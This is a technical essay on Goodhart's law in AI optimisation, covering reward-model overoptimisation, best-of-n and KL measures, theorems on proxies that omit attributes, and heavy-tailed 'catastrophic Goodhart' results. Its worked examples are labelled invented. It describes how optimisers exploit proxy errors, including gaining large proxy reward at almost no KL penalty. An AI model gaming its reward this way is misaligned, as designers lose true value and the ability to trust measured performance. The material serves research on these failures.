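# Unlimited optimisation of a fixed proxy: what Goodhart arguments show, and what changes when the proxy improves too

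## The argument and the two quantities it sends to a limit

Goodhart's law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point in 1975 about British monetary policy. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers per line of code. This made the line count an even worse measure of productivity than before.

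In AI research, Goodhart's law has become an argument about optimisation. A designer who wants something that nobody can write down exactly gives the system a score to maximise instead. The argument claims that if the system optimises the score hard enough, the result gets worse by the designer's own standards. Many versions hold the score fixed and let the optimisation increase without bound. But developers who train language models on human preferences often collect new judgements and retrain the score as the model changes. The strength of the optimisation and the accuracy of the score then both change, and the outcome can depend on which changes faster.

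### Terms

The *true utility*, V, is the designer's actual goal, and the *proxy*, U, is the measurable stand-in that the optimiser receives. In preference training the proxy is a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts a language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model.

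Optimisation starts from a *base policy*, the probability distribution of the model's outputs before optimisation. The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the base policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest scorer. With n = 1 nothing changes, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

A measure of pressure that applies to other methods too is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the optimised policy π with the base policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that π produces, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At 10 nats, the outputs of the optimised policy are about 22,000 times as probable as they were under the base policy, taking a geometric average. For best-of-n the usual formula is

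KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Each of the base policy's outputs has a position u in the ranking by proxy score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed, while for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Over best-of-n draws, the logarithm of that density averages log n − (n−1)/n, with the first term coming from the factor n and the second from uⁿ⁻¹. This result doesn't depend on what the proxy rewards. Increasing n sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, raises it from about 5.9 nats to about 10. The larger figure is the highest n tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

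Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better output almost every time, and the true KL never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without bound. The formula is accurate as long as the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n does, so the same KL does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

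*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true utility falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, during training against a fixed reward model, performance by human standards usually improves at first and then often declines. Asking people at every step is expensive, so experimenters often use a *gold reward model*, usually a much larger network than the proxy, as a stand-in for true utility.

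*Proxy fidelity* is how closely U matches V, but the term is ambiguous unless we specify whether we mean on average or in the worst case. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, average the squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base policy's outputs. A proxy can do very well on this measure and still be badly wrong about outputs that the base policy almost never produces.

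### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The proxy differs from true utility somewhere among the outputs within the optimiser's reach.
2. Stronger optimisation finds the places where the proxy scores too high.
3. The proxy stays as it is in the meantime.
4. Optimisation pressure grows without bound.
5. So true utility eventually falls.

The conclusion is stronger than it may look. *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximising the proxy raises true utility by less than maximising true utility would, is a tautology. The second, that maximising the proxy hard enough lowers true utility, need not hold for an arbitrary pair of proxy and goal.

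*Goodhart's Curse* (a name coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk) uses auctions to explain why stronger optimisation finds a proxy's errors. Even if every bidder makes an unbiased estimate of an item's value, the winner is probably someone who guessed too high. Choosing the action with the highest estimated utility also tends to select an overestimate, and it favours actions whose estimates are noisy. Suppose five actions have true utility 10 and estimates with a standard deviation of 2, and five others have true utility −20 and estimates with a standard deviation of 100. If the errors are normally distributed, one of the five bad actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. A wider search has more chances to find such overestimates, so a more powerful optimiser can exploit smaller flaws.

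According to the same article, nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. The article also gives a counterexample. If proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, picking the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high goal value. The chosen option tends to fall short of what its proxy value suggests, but harder selection continues to raise the goal value on average.

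Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention on the system breaks the link through which the proxy tracked the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the choice of proxy.

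The joint normal case is regressional, and it yields only the tautology. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they measured in gold reward mainly to the extremal effect. They do not expect that their experiments captured the adversarial effect, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Each premise has its own literature. On the first, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that when resources are limited, a fixed proxy that omits something the designer values can eventually leave the designer arbitrarily worse off. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the newest formal version of the argument, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a fixed proxy would have to contain to be safe.

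The agent knows its environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that lead to them. Catastrophe means performance below a threshold between two baselines. One is the performance of a policy picked in ignorance, such as that of a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other is the performance of the fully capable agent when it maximises an arbitrary reward function, which is much lower in the cases considered.

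The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must carry. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the attainability of the most attainable outcome, where an outcome's attainability is the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about. The second factor is needed because circumstances may rule out any single good outcome, so the proxy has to identify a long list of alternatives.

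For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might include millions or billions of outcomes. The size of the bound depends entirely on inputs like these. With a threshold of 0.5, an attainability of one in a million, and an arbitrary-reward baseline (its mean plus half a standard deviation) of 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so supplying that many bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is a large but not astronomical amount of labelling, about twenty times the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues generated for their experiments.

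The theorem also assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about the rest. An extension allows perfect generalisation within clusters of outcomes and none between them. Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would stop the proxy from failing, because clustering leaves the attainability factor unchanged in a deterministic world where the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. How far real reward models generalise is an empirical question.

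The premise that stronger optimisation finds the errors is the least secure as a general statement, because it depends largely on the shape of the error and on how the optimiser uses the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports only a very weak effect when the error is normally distributed. When the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Unlimited computation also need not put unlimited pressure on the proxy. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value, and that another algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, avoids this even as n goes to infinity. It penalises policies that put far more weight on an output than the base policy does. In their test on school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then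 declined, while the pessimistic algorithm stopped pushing up the proxy score at a level set by its regularisation parameter.

Only some training procedures keep the proxy fixed. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrinks with each round of retraining, though the improvement begins to level off after three rounds. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a reason to expect some overoptimisation to remain. If the formal target that defines what the system should learn differs from what people want, that difference remains however close the system's estimate gets to the target.

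The argument also assumes unbounded optimisation pressure, which no actual training run applies. Developers stop early or penalise distance from the base policy. Marklund and colleagues prove under a mild condition that for any budget of bits, however small, optimising some proxy within that budget at some positive level of pressure beats the best policy chosen in ignorance of the true reward. This is an existence result, so a designer still has to find the right level. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that true reward commonly rises before it falls. It also notes that a rule that stops training before any plausible true reward declines may give up some of the actual true reward.

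### A rare flaw, and two orders of going to the limit

A small invented example shows the role of the limits. It uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy and does not model any trained system.

Suppose that a fraction q of the base policy's outputs is flawed. Each flawed output gets the top proxy score, 1, and has true utility −100. The proxy scores all the other outputs correctly, and their utilities are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever at least one turns up among the n candidates. The chance that none does is (1−q)ⁿ, and the winner is then the best of n uniform draws, which averages n/(n+1). Expected true utility is therefore

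V(n, q) = (1−q)ⁿ · n/(n+1) − 100 · (1 − (1−q)ⁿ).

With one flawed output in a million, q = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives:

| Candidates n | Chance of at least one flawed candidate | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −63 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | −100 |

The expected proxy score rises towards 1 all the way down the table. With a hundred candidates, the designer gets nearly all the benefit of selection at very little risk, but with ten thousand, a 1% chance of a true value of −100 cancels that benefit. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms the failure is extremal, since the proxy is exact everywhere except at its very top. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. A check of 1,000 random outputs has a 0.1% chance of including a flawed one, and the mean squared error over the base policy's outputs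 is only about 0.01, even though the proxy is off by 101 in the worst case.

The policy also moves only a limited distance from where it started, even as n grows without limit. The flawed outputs tie for the highest proxy score, so if ties are broken at random, best-of-n ends up drawing at random from the flawed fraction, and each flawed output becomes 1/q times as probable as before. The true KL therefore levels off at log(1/q), about 13.8 nats here, while the value given by the standard formula keeps increasing with n.

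Now let the flaw become rarer as well. Hold q at any positive value and send n to infinity: (1−q)ⁿ vanishes and true utility goes to −100. This happens for every positive q, so sending q to zero afterwards still leaves −100. Take the steps in the opposite order, with n held fixed while q goes to zero, and true utility becomes n/(n+1), which then goes to 1 as n grows. In symbols:

lim(q→0) lim(n→∞) V(n, q) = −100

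lim(n→∞) lim(q→0) V(n, q) = 1

These are *iterated limits*, in which one variable is taken to its limit before the other changes. The two orders would agree if V converged in n at a similar rate for every q. It does not, because the flaw dominates only from around n = 1/q, which grows as q shrinks.

An argument that holds the proxy fixed and lets optimisation pressure grow without bound takes n to infinity at a given q. The limit of −100 is correct for that case. Using it as a forecast for a proxy that keeps improving assumes that optimisation finishes before the improvement begins. The limit of 1 rests on an equally odd assumption, that the proxy becomes perfect before anyone optimises hard.

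In a *joint limit* both quantities move together at stated relative rates. Let n grow and q shrink so that their product nq, roughly the expected number of flawed candidates in the sample, stays at a constant c. Then (1−q)ⁿ tends to e⁻ᶜ, and true utility tends to

101·e⁻ᶜ − 100.

The limit is 0.90 for c = 0.001, about zero for c = 0.01, −8.6 for c = 0.1 and −63 for c = 1. Any value between −100 and 1 is the limit for some c. If q falls faster than 1/n, such as 1/n², the limit is 1. If it falls more slowly, such as 1/√n, the limit is −100. In all of these cases fidelity improves only on average, because the worst-case error stays at 101 as long as a flawed output remains possible.

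The more harmful a flaw is, the smaller the product has to be for selection to break even. With a true utility of −H instead of −100, the limit is zero at c = log(1 + 1/H), which is close to 1/H for large H. A flaw a hundred times as harmful therefore has to be about a hundred times rarer at the same n.

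## Goals left out of the proxy when resources are limited

In the rare-flaw example, the proxy scored almost every output correctly. A proxy can also leave out something the designer cares about, which makes it incomplete for every output. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned informally that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. A conference referee credited Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with turning this remark into a formal model. The model replaces "often" with exact conditions, so we can check how much of the conclusion comes from unlimited optimisation and how much from other assumptions.

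### The model

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each *attribute* the designer cares about. True utility V(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Raising an attribute therefore uses resources, and lowering one frees them. Each attribute i has a *floor*, bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

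The designer can include only J of the L attributes in the proxy, which is a fixed, continuous function that increases with each of those J attributes. The optimiser moves the state along a continuous path through feasible states, and time on this path represents optimisation pressure. Over time, the proxy score approaches its *supremum*, the least upper bound on the scores of feasible states, or grows without limit if there is no bound. The model assumes nothing else about the optimiser, so the theorems apply to any algorithm that meets these conditions.

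Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. As it optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. True utility follows the same pattern whichever two attributes the proxy counts.

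### Two theorems about omitted attributes

By Theorem 1, if the state converges as the proxy is optimised, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free resources that could be spent on a counted attribute to raise the proxy score, so the final state would not have been the proxy's maximum. This doesn't yet show any harm. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark, the final state may even be optimal, since the omitted attributes may be worth giving up.

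Theorem 2 establishes harm under a further condition. For every utility level v, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and V(s) ≥ v must be *compact*, meaning it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, a big enough change to the world in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than v. The set is defined without regard to the floors. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute k and any utility level v, there is a number B such that true utility eventually falls to v or lower if the floor of k lies below B.

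By compactness, some state s* has the highest proxy score among the states with true utility of at least v. If the floor of attribute k leaves room to lower k slightly from its value at s*, moving the freed resources to a counted attribute gives a feasible state with a higher proxy score. The supremum of the proxy score is therefore above the score of s*. The optimiser's score approaches that supremum, so it eventually passes the score of s*. From then on, true utility is below v, because no state with true utility of at least v scores higher than s*.

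Theorem 2 also has a converse. Without compactness, at least one incomplete proxy can reach its supremum along some path on which true utility keeps returning to a fixed level or better. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, where x + y may not exceed 5 and true utility is x + 2y. A proxy that counts only y leads the optimiser to sacrifice x for y indefinitely, and each trade raises true utility. In the same world, a proxy that counts only x leads the optimiser to lower true utility without limit. Compactness is thus the condition for *every* incomplete proxy to fail, but a particular proxy can fail without it.

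The meaning of Theorem 2 depends on the order of its quantifiers. For each utility level there is a floor low enough that optimisation ends below that level. No single floor is low enough for all levels, because V rises with every attribute, so true utility can never be lower than V(b₁, …, b_L), its value when every attribute is at its floor. The damage in any one world with given floors is therefore limited, and the arbitrarily bad outcome that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe requires a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. This again involves two limits, in which time goes to infinity first and the floors then go to minus infinity.

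### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the floors matter. True utility is s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, and the constraint is

exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) ≤ 4.

Compactness holds here because no attribute can exceed log 4, about 1.39, and so none can be lower than v − 3 log 4 if the sum is at least v.

The proxy is s₁ + s₂. The starting state is (−2, −2, 0.62, 0.62), which uses almost exactly the whole budget and has a true utility of about −2.75. Suppose that the optimiser wastes no resources and keeps the two counted attributes equal to each other, and likewise the two omitted ones. The state then passes through these values, as far down as the floors of the omitted attributes allow:

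| Each omitted attribute | Each counted attribute | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (start) | −2.00 | −4.00 | −2.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| −2 | 0.62 | 1.25 | −2.75 |
| −5 | 0.69 | 1.380 | −8.62 |
| −10 | 0.69 | 1.386 | −18.61 |

True utility first rises to 0, the best feasible value, and then falls. If the omitted attributes have floors at −1, optimisation ends there with a true utility of about −1.0, which is worse than the peak but still much better than the start. With floors at −10, the same proxy and optimiser end at about −18.6. The designer breaks even with floors at −2, where the counted and omitted attributes have swapped values. Guaranteeing a result below −10 requires floors below about −5.7, and a result below −100 requires floors below about −50.7.

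To explain the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂V/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example this is exp(−sᵢ). At the start, a counted attribute has a sensitivity of 7.4 and an omitted one 0.54, so moving resources from the omitted attributes to the counted ones is an excellent trade. At the peak all four sensitivities equal 1. By the time the omitted attributes have fallen to −1, theirs is 2.7 and that of the counted attributes is 0.61. The proxy still rewards the trade, which now destroys value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use sensitivities to decide which attributes a regularly updated proxy should count.

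Proposition 1 uses sensitivity to give a test for compactness. Three conditions are jointly sufficient:

1. Each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
2. V and C are both sums of separate functions, one for each attribute.
3. The resource cost of raising an attribute by one unit, ∂C/∂sᵢ, never drops below some fixed positive number.

The first condition combines decreasing marginal utility with increasing opportunity cost. The second excludes attributes that are worth more together, such as food and clean water. The conditions are not necessary for compactness. The worked example fails the third, because exp(sᵢ) shrinks towards zero as sᵢ falls, but compactness still holds.

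### When attributes do not compete

A conference referee wrote that the assumptions of strict increase in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's submission were "doing a lot of work". The proof of Theorem 1 uses them to show that lowering an omitted attribute frees resources that a counted attribute can use, which is why the omitted attribute falls. If the two attributes draw on separate budgets, the optimiser gains nothing by lowering the omitted one, so the theorem no longer predicts where it ends up, and it may well stay where it was.

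The recommendation example runs into this problem. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. Once diversity has fallen to zero, pushing it lower would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the optimiser stops there. The proxy's maximum has revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two attributes at zero. True utility there is about 14.1, while the best possible value is 20. A system that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, ends up worse off, but the loss is modest and lower floors would not increase it.

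Attributes can also be linked so that a counted one cannot rise far unless an omitted one rises too. In the worked example, if the omitted attributes can never be more than 2 below the counted ones, true utility ends at about −1.7 even without floors. Such a link works like a floor that moves with the proxy. But it may hold only among states that are easy to reach, and a more capable optimiser could reach states where it breaks, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal effect.

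Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider forbidding the trade altogether by requiring the optimiser to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy equals true utility with those values filled in, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. This rule prevents overoptimisation, but it may also prevent gains in true utility. In the worked example, the starting state uses practically the whole budget, so an optimiser under this rule could achieve almost none of the available improvement of 2.75. Another referee objected that holding an attribute constant can itself be undesirable. If a growing tree's height were an omitted attribute, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree back.

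### Floors and utilities with a lower bound

Neth makes two criticisms of the compactness condition. The first is that it is too weak to explain why optimising a proxy leaves people worse off, because a floor can limit how much of the neglected goal is lost. In his example, the designer values happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising a proxy that counts only happiness brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero. Compactness holds wherever people start, but someone who started at (3, 3) loses utility, while someone who started at (2, 2) gains a little.

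His other criticism is that compactness is too strong, since it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If utility never falls below some level v, then all states with C(s) ≤ 0 have a utility of at least v. The set of these states is unbounded, and so not compact, because lowering attributes never violates the constraint. But bounding utility doesn't prevent the failure. In the worked example, replacing V with 1/(1 + exp(−V)) keeps utility between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. With floors at −10, utility starts at 0.06, rises to 0.5 and ends at practically zero. The designer still ends up worse off than at the start, though the loss can't exceed 0.06.

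So whether "arbitrarily bad" means anything depends on the scale we use for utility. Marklund and colleagues avoid the issue by limiting true reward to the range from −1 to 1. They also list Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among the works whose dangerous scenarios might be easy to avoid.

Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions that need no absolute scale. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy then fails to maximise true utility. *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims, and this result establishes only the weaker one, that maximising the proxy does less good than maximising the goal.

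The stronger claim rests on *Actual Balance*, the condition that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that losing it completely would make any feasible world worse than today's. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might accept slightly less significant papers in return for many more of them, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers could make up for it. Under Actual Balance, a proxy optimiser that converges always ends in a worse state than it started in. The condition needs only a ranking of states, so it applies whether or not utility has a lower bound.

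Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. If the floors of the two omitted attributes in the worked example are set at −3, optimisation ends at a utility of about −4.7, clearly below the start. This harm comes from losing both attributes together. A state with only one of them at −3, and the other three attributes at their best, has a utility of about −2.2, which is better than the start, so Actual Balance fails.

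Neth's condition is also easier to apply than compactness. A designer can ask whether completely losing something the proxy leaves out would outweigh every gain the proxy could bring, without having to consider states infinitely far away. For a power station, losing the neighbours' health would surely outweigh those gains, but losing the typeface of the annual report surely would not. In the model, floors determine how bad a complete loss is.

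### Stopping short of the supremum

Theorem 2 requires the proxy score to approach its supremum, and in the worked example most of the harm comes with the last small gains in that score. When the omitted attributes fall from −5 to −10, the proxy score rises by less than 0.007 while true utility falls by 10. An efficient optimiser that stopped at a proxy score of 1.25, about 0.14 below what it could reach without floors, would leave the designer no worse off than at the start.

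Without floors, an optimiser whose proxy score is a small amount ε below the supremum can have a true utility of at most about

2 log ε + 1.39.

Each tenfold reduction in the shortfall lowers this ceiling on true utility by 4.6. The ceiling reaches −100 only when the optimiser is within about 10⁻²² of the supremum. The logarithm comes from the exponential constraint, and a different constraint would give a different rate. Theorem 2 itself gives no rate. Neth observes that any claim about the speed of failure needs substantive assumptions about the optimiser's path.

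The ceiling applies to an optimiser that wastes nothing. A wasteful one could do the damage much earlier, destroying omitted attributes for negligible gain or none, because the proxy score is the same whether an omitted attribute is at −1 or −1,000. A shortfall in the proxy score therefore protects the designer only if the optimiser is also reluctant to change things without reason.

### Proxies that count everything with the wrong weights

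A natural fix is to include every attribute in the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what can still go wrong with *tradeoff proxies*, which are continuous and increase with every attribute people care about, but may trade one attribute against another at the wrong rate. The set of feasible attribute values is bounded, which by itself limits the damage.

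Their result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For a given level of true utility, some tradeoff proxy leads to that level or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has true utility at or below it. Here "leads to" means that expected true utility must end at or below the level for every starting distribution and every optimiser that concentrates probability on high proxy scores.

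Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Even so, some proxy that rises with both leads it to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if the feasible set contains a point that is neither better nor worse in all respects than any other point. Cross and colleagues consider feasible sets of this shape possible but not very natural.

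Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 shows that every proxy that omits an attribute fails if the floors are low enough, whereas Cross and colleagues show only that some complete proxy fails. They stress that their results do not indicate how likely training is to produce such a proxy. The worked example suggests how extreme it may have to be. With floors at −10 for all four attributes, the worst point on the frontier has three attributes at their floors and a true utility of about −28.6. Maximising a weighted sum of the attributes leads there only if one attribute has about 88,000 times the weight of each of the others.

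Smaller errors in the weights do much less damage. Remove the floors altogether and let the proxy be ρ(s₁ + s₂) + s₃ + s₄, so that it counts everything but gives the first two attributes ρ times the weight they deserve. Its maximum has a true utility of

2 log(4ρ/(1+ρ)²).

True utility at the proxy's maximum is −0.24 for ρ = 2, −2.2 for ρ = 10 and −6.5 for ρ = 100. It falls without limit only as ρ goes to infinity, which amounts to leaving the other two attributes out of the proxy. As ρ approaches 1, the loss from unlimited optimisation shrinks to zero. With the rare flaw, taking the two limits in different orders gave −100 and 1, but here both orders give 0, the best feasible value, because a small error in the weights moves the proxy's maximum only slightly.

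## Random error in the proxy: when unlimited selection still helps

A proxy can cover everything the designer cares about, with the right weights, and still be inaccurate because each measurement contains random error. For example, a human rater may mark an answer too high or too low depending on mood. In the simplest model, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is an output's true utility and X is the error. Suppose that V and X both average zero over the base policy's outputs and are independent, so an output's true utility doesn't help predict its error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is the regressional mechanism.

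### Normally distributed error

If V and X are both normally distributed, the average true utility of outputs with a given proxy score is a linear function of that score, with slope Cov(U, V)/Var(U). Because the error is independent of V, the covariance is simply Var(V), which gives

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

So a fixed share of any increase in the proxy score is true utility, however high the score already is, and the rest is error. With Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 4, the share is one fifth, and best-of-n gives these averages:

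| Candidates n | Proxy score of the winner | True utility of the winner | True utility with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.72 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.9 | 2.17 | 4.86 |

The winner's score overstates its utility by a factor of five in every row, but more selection still increases true utility. Going from ten thousand candidates to a million adds another 0.45. True utility keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but more and more slowly, because the expected maximum of n normal draws grows roughly like √(2 log n).

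In this case, true utility grows without bound as n goes to infinity, even though the proxy stays fixed. Shrinking the error as well only increases the share that goes to V, so the order of the limits doesn't matter. The counterexample in *Goodhart's Curse* relies on the same fact.

### Errors with heavier tails

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, as with power laws and the lognormal. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as with the normal and the exponential.

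Suppose the optimiser accepts any output with a proxy score of at least t. An output with utility v passes if its error is at least t − v, so a better output can pass with a smaller error. The next table shows how many times as likely an output of utility 2 is to pass as an output of utility 0.

| Error distribution | t = 10 | t = 20 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 110 | 15,000 | 3 × 10²¹ |
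| Exponential, mean 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(X > x) = x⁻³ | 1.95 | 1.37 | 1.06 |

As the threshold rises, the better output's advantage grows if the error is normal, stays the same if it is exponential, and disappears if it follows the power law. Under the power law, nearly every output that passes a threshold of 100 does so because of a single huge error, so two extra units of utility make little difference.

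In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general theorems about the normal-like and power-law-like cases. Thomas and Kwa published the original proofs in a 2023 post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. It requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to go to zero as t grows, which rules out exponential tails. If V has no upper bound, E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity as t does.

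Theorem 5 covers *subexponential* error, a slightly narrower class than heavy-tailed error. The sum of two independent subexponential errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, which means that a huge sum almost always comes from one huge term. V must also have a lighter tail than the error X, by enough that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p above 1. Then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to E[V], the average of V before any selection.

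The proof divides the possible values of V into four ranges:

- Around zero, in a range that slowly widens with t, the tail of the error is so flat that passing the threshold barely changes the distribution of V.
- Very low values of V are rare to begin with, and need an even larger error to pass.
- Moderately high values need V and X both to be unusually large, which is less likely than one enormous error.
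- Values of V close to t or above it could pass almost unaided, but V's tail is too light for them to matter.

Only the range around zero contributes in the limit, and there V is distributed as it was before selection.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*. One forum reader objected to the name because ending up where you started is not very bad. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network completely losing one skill while learning another. The objection reflects a limit of the model. With independent error, a better output always has at least as good a chance of a high score as a worse one, so selecting for high scores can lose gains that milder selection would have kept, but it can't bring average utility below its starting value.

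Exponential error is the boundary case between lighter-tailed and heavy-tailed error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, utility is uniform between 0 and 1, and under exponential error expected utility rises for a while and then stays constant. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Whether or Where?* for best-of-n with bounded utility. As n grows, expected utility approaches its maximum under normal error, levels off below it under Laplace error (a two-sided exponential), and returns to its starting average under heavy-tailed error.

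With exponential error, a more accurate proxy has a higher plateau. For uniform utility, the plateau is 0.66 when the error has a mean of 0.5, and 0.90 when the mean is 0.1. With heavy-tailed error, the limit is 0.5 for any fixed error scale, however small. If the error shrinks to zero before n grows, the limit is 1. The result therefore depends on the order in which the two limits are taken, as it did for the rare flaw.

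These limits don't show how soon the decline begins. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates and gave V twice the standard deviation of the error. With normal error, V rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t error (the latter is bell-shaped with power-law tails), V began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases and peaked only near the top of the range in the sixth. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, Student-t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, which have the heaviest tails, all produced a decline by n = 512, the largest n they tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually return to its starting average.

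### Huge proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Developers often train with a penalty on KL divergence, hoping that a policy close to the base policy can't exploit the proxy much. Kwa and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that this fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. For any reward level M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution with average reward above M and KL divergence from the original below ε.

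The construction starts with a high reward level t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. It multiplies the probability of every output above t by one common factor and scales down all the others equally. A probability of c/t now falls on rewards larger than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(reward > t)).

If the reward is normal, the logarithm grows like t² and the penalty increases with t, but if the reward is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the penalty approaches zero as t increases. The gain can be any size because c can be any number.

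Suppose P(reward > x) = x⁻³ under the base policy, t = 10⁶ and c = 10. The reward exceeds t once in 10¹⁸ outputs under the base policy, and once in 100,000 under the new policy. The average reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base policy of roughly 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

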